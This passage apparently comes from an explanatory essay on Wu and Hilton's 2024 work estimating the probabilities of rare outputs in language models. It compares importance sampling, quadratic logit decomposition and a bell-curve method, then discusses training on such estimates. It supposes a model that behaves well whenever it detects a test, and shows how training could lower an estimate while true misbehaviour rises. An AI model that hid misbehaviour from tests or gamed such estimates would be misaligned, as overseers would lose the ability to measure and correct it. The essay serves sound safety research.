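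Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimates of this kind on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight ways of generating random prompts, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of code. For each combination, they picked 256 tokens that the model produces with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion samples, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost never produce a given one of these tokens.

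Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes the triggering prompts 100,000 times as common, an output with a true probability of one in ten million would appear in about 1% of samples, which is easy to measure. Each appearance is then counted as 1/100,000. One method adjusts the probability of each token separately, and the other changes one token at a time in a random walk guided by gradients, much like GCG.

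The other two methods work even if no sample produces the rare output. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's internal activations just before the last step on random prompts and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It assumes the parts are independent, so any first part can be paired with any second part, and 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token. The other method fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score.

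Both importance-sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. The random walk did better on the larger models, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there.

These results probably overstate how well all four methods would work in practice. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, and nobody would have those probabilities for a real catastrophe. The prompts were also strings of independently chosen tokens and the behaviour was a single token, a setup they acknowledge is unrealistic.

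### Training on an estimate

Wu and Hilton propose training a model to lower its estimated probability of producing a bad output. When the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, because the method has to find prompts that cause the bad output. If it finds none, the estimate is zero and gives no training signal. Quadratic logit decomposition can still give a positive estimate in that case, which training can then lower.

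Wu and Hilton's example of a hopeless search is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but it is easy to estimate that a random input has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of giving it. The practical worry is a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution of prompts that gives some probability to every input the model might receive in use, and then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic.

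They didn't train any model this way. An estimate without a proof can fall while the true rate of misbehavior rises. Suppose a model misbehaves exactly when two internal signals are both high, and each is high on 0.1% of prompts. If the signals are independent, the true rate is one in a million, and so is an estimate that assumes independence. Now suppose training makes each signal high on only 0.01% of prompts, but always on the same ones. The estimate falls to one in 100 million, while the true rate rises to one in 10,000.

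A sound bound rules out this mistake. Two signals can't both be high more often than either one is, so the proved limit would be 0.1% before training and 0.01% after it. The true rate still rose in this example, but it never passed the limit. However, the limit starts a thousand times higher than the true rate. To prove a rate below one in a million, an engineer would have to make at least one of the signals that rare, however training had linked them.

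It is an open question how often training would exploit an estimate like this. The risk is probably highest when the estimate is the only training signal, because training would then reward any dependence between the parts that lowers the estimate. A separate estimate not used in training would be a useful check. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a newer method, which searches through activations for rare events, as "diagnostic rather than defensive". It also cites later work by Wu and colleagues that adds guarantees to such estimates, but only for networks with random weights and simple input distributions.
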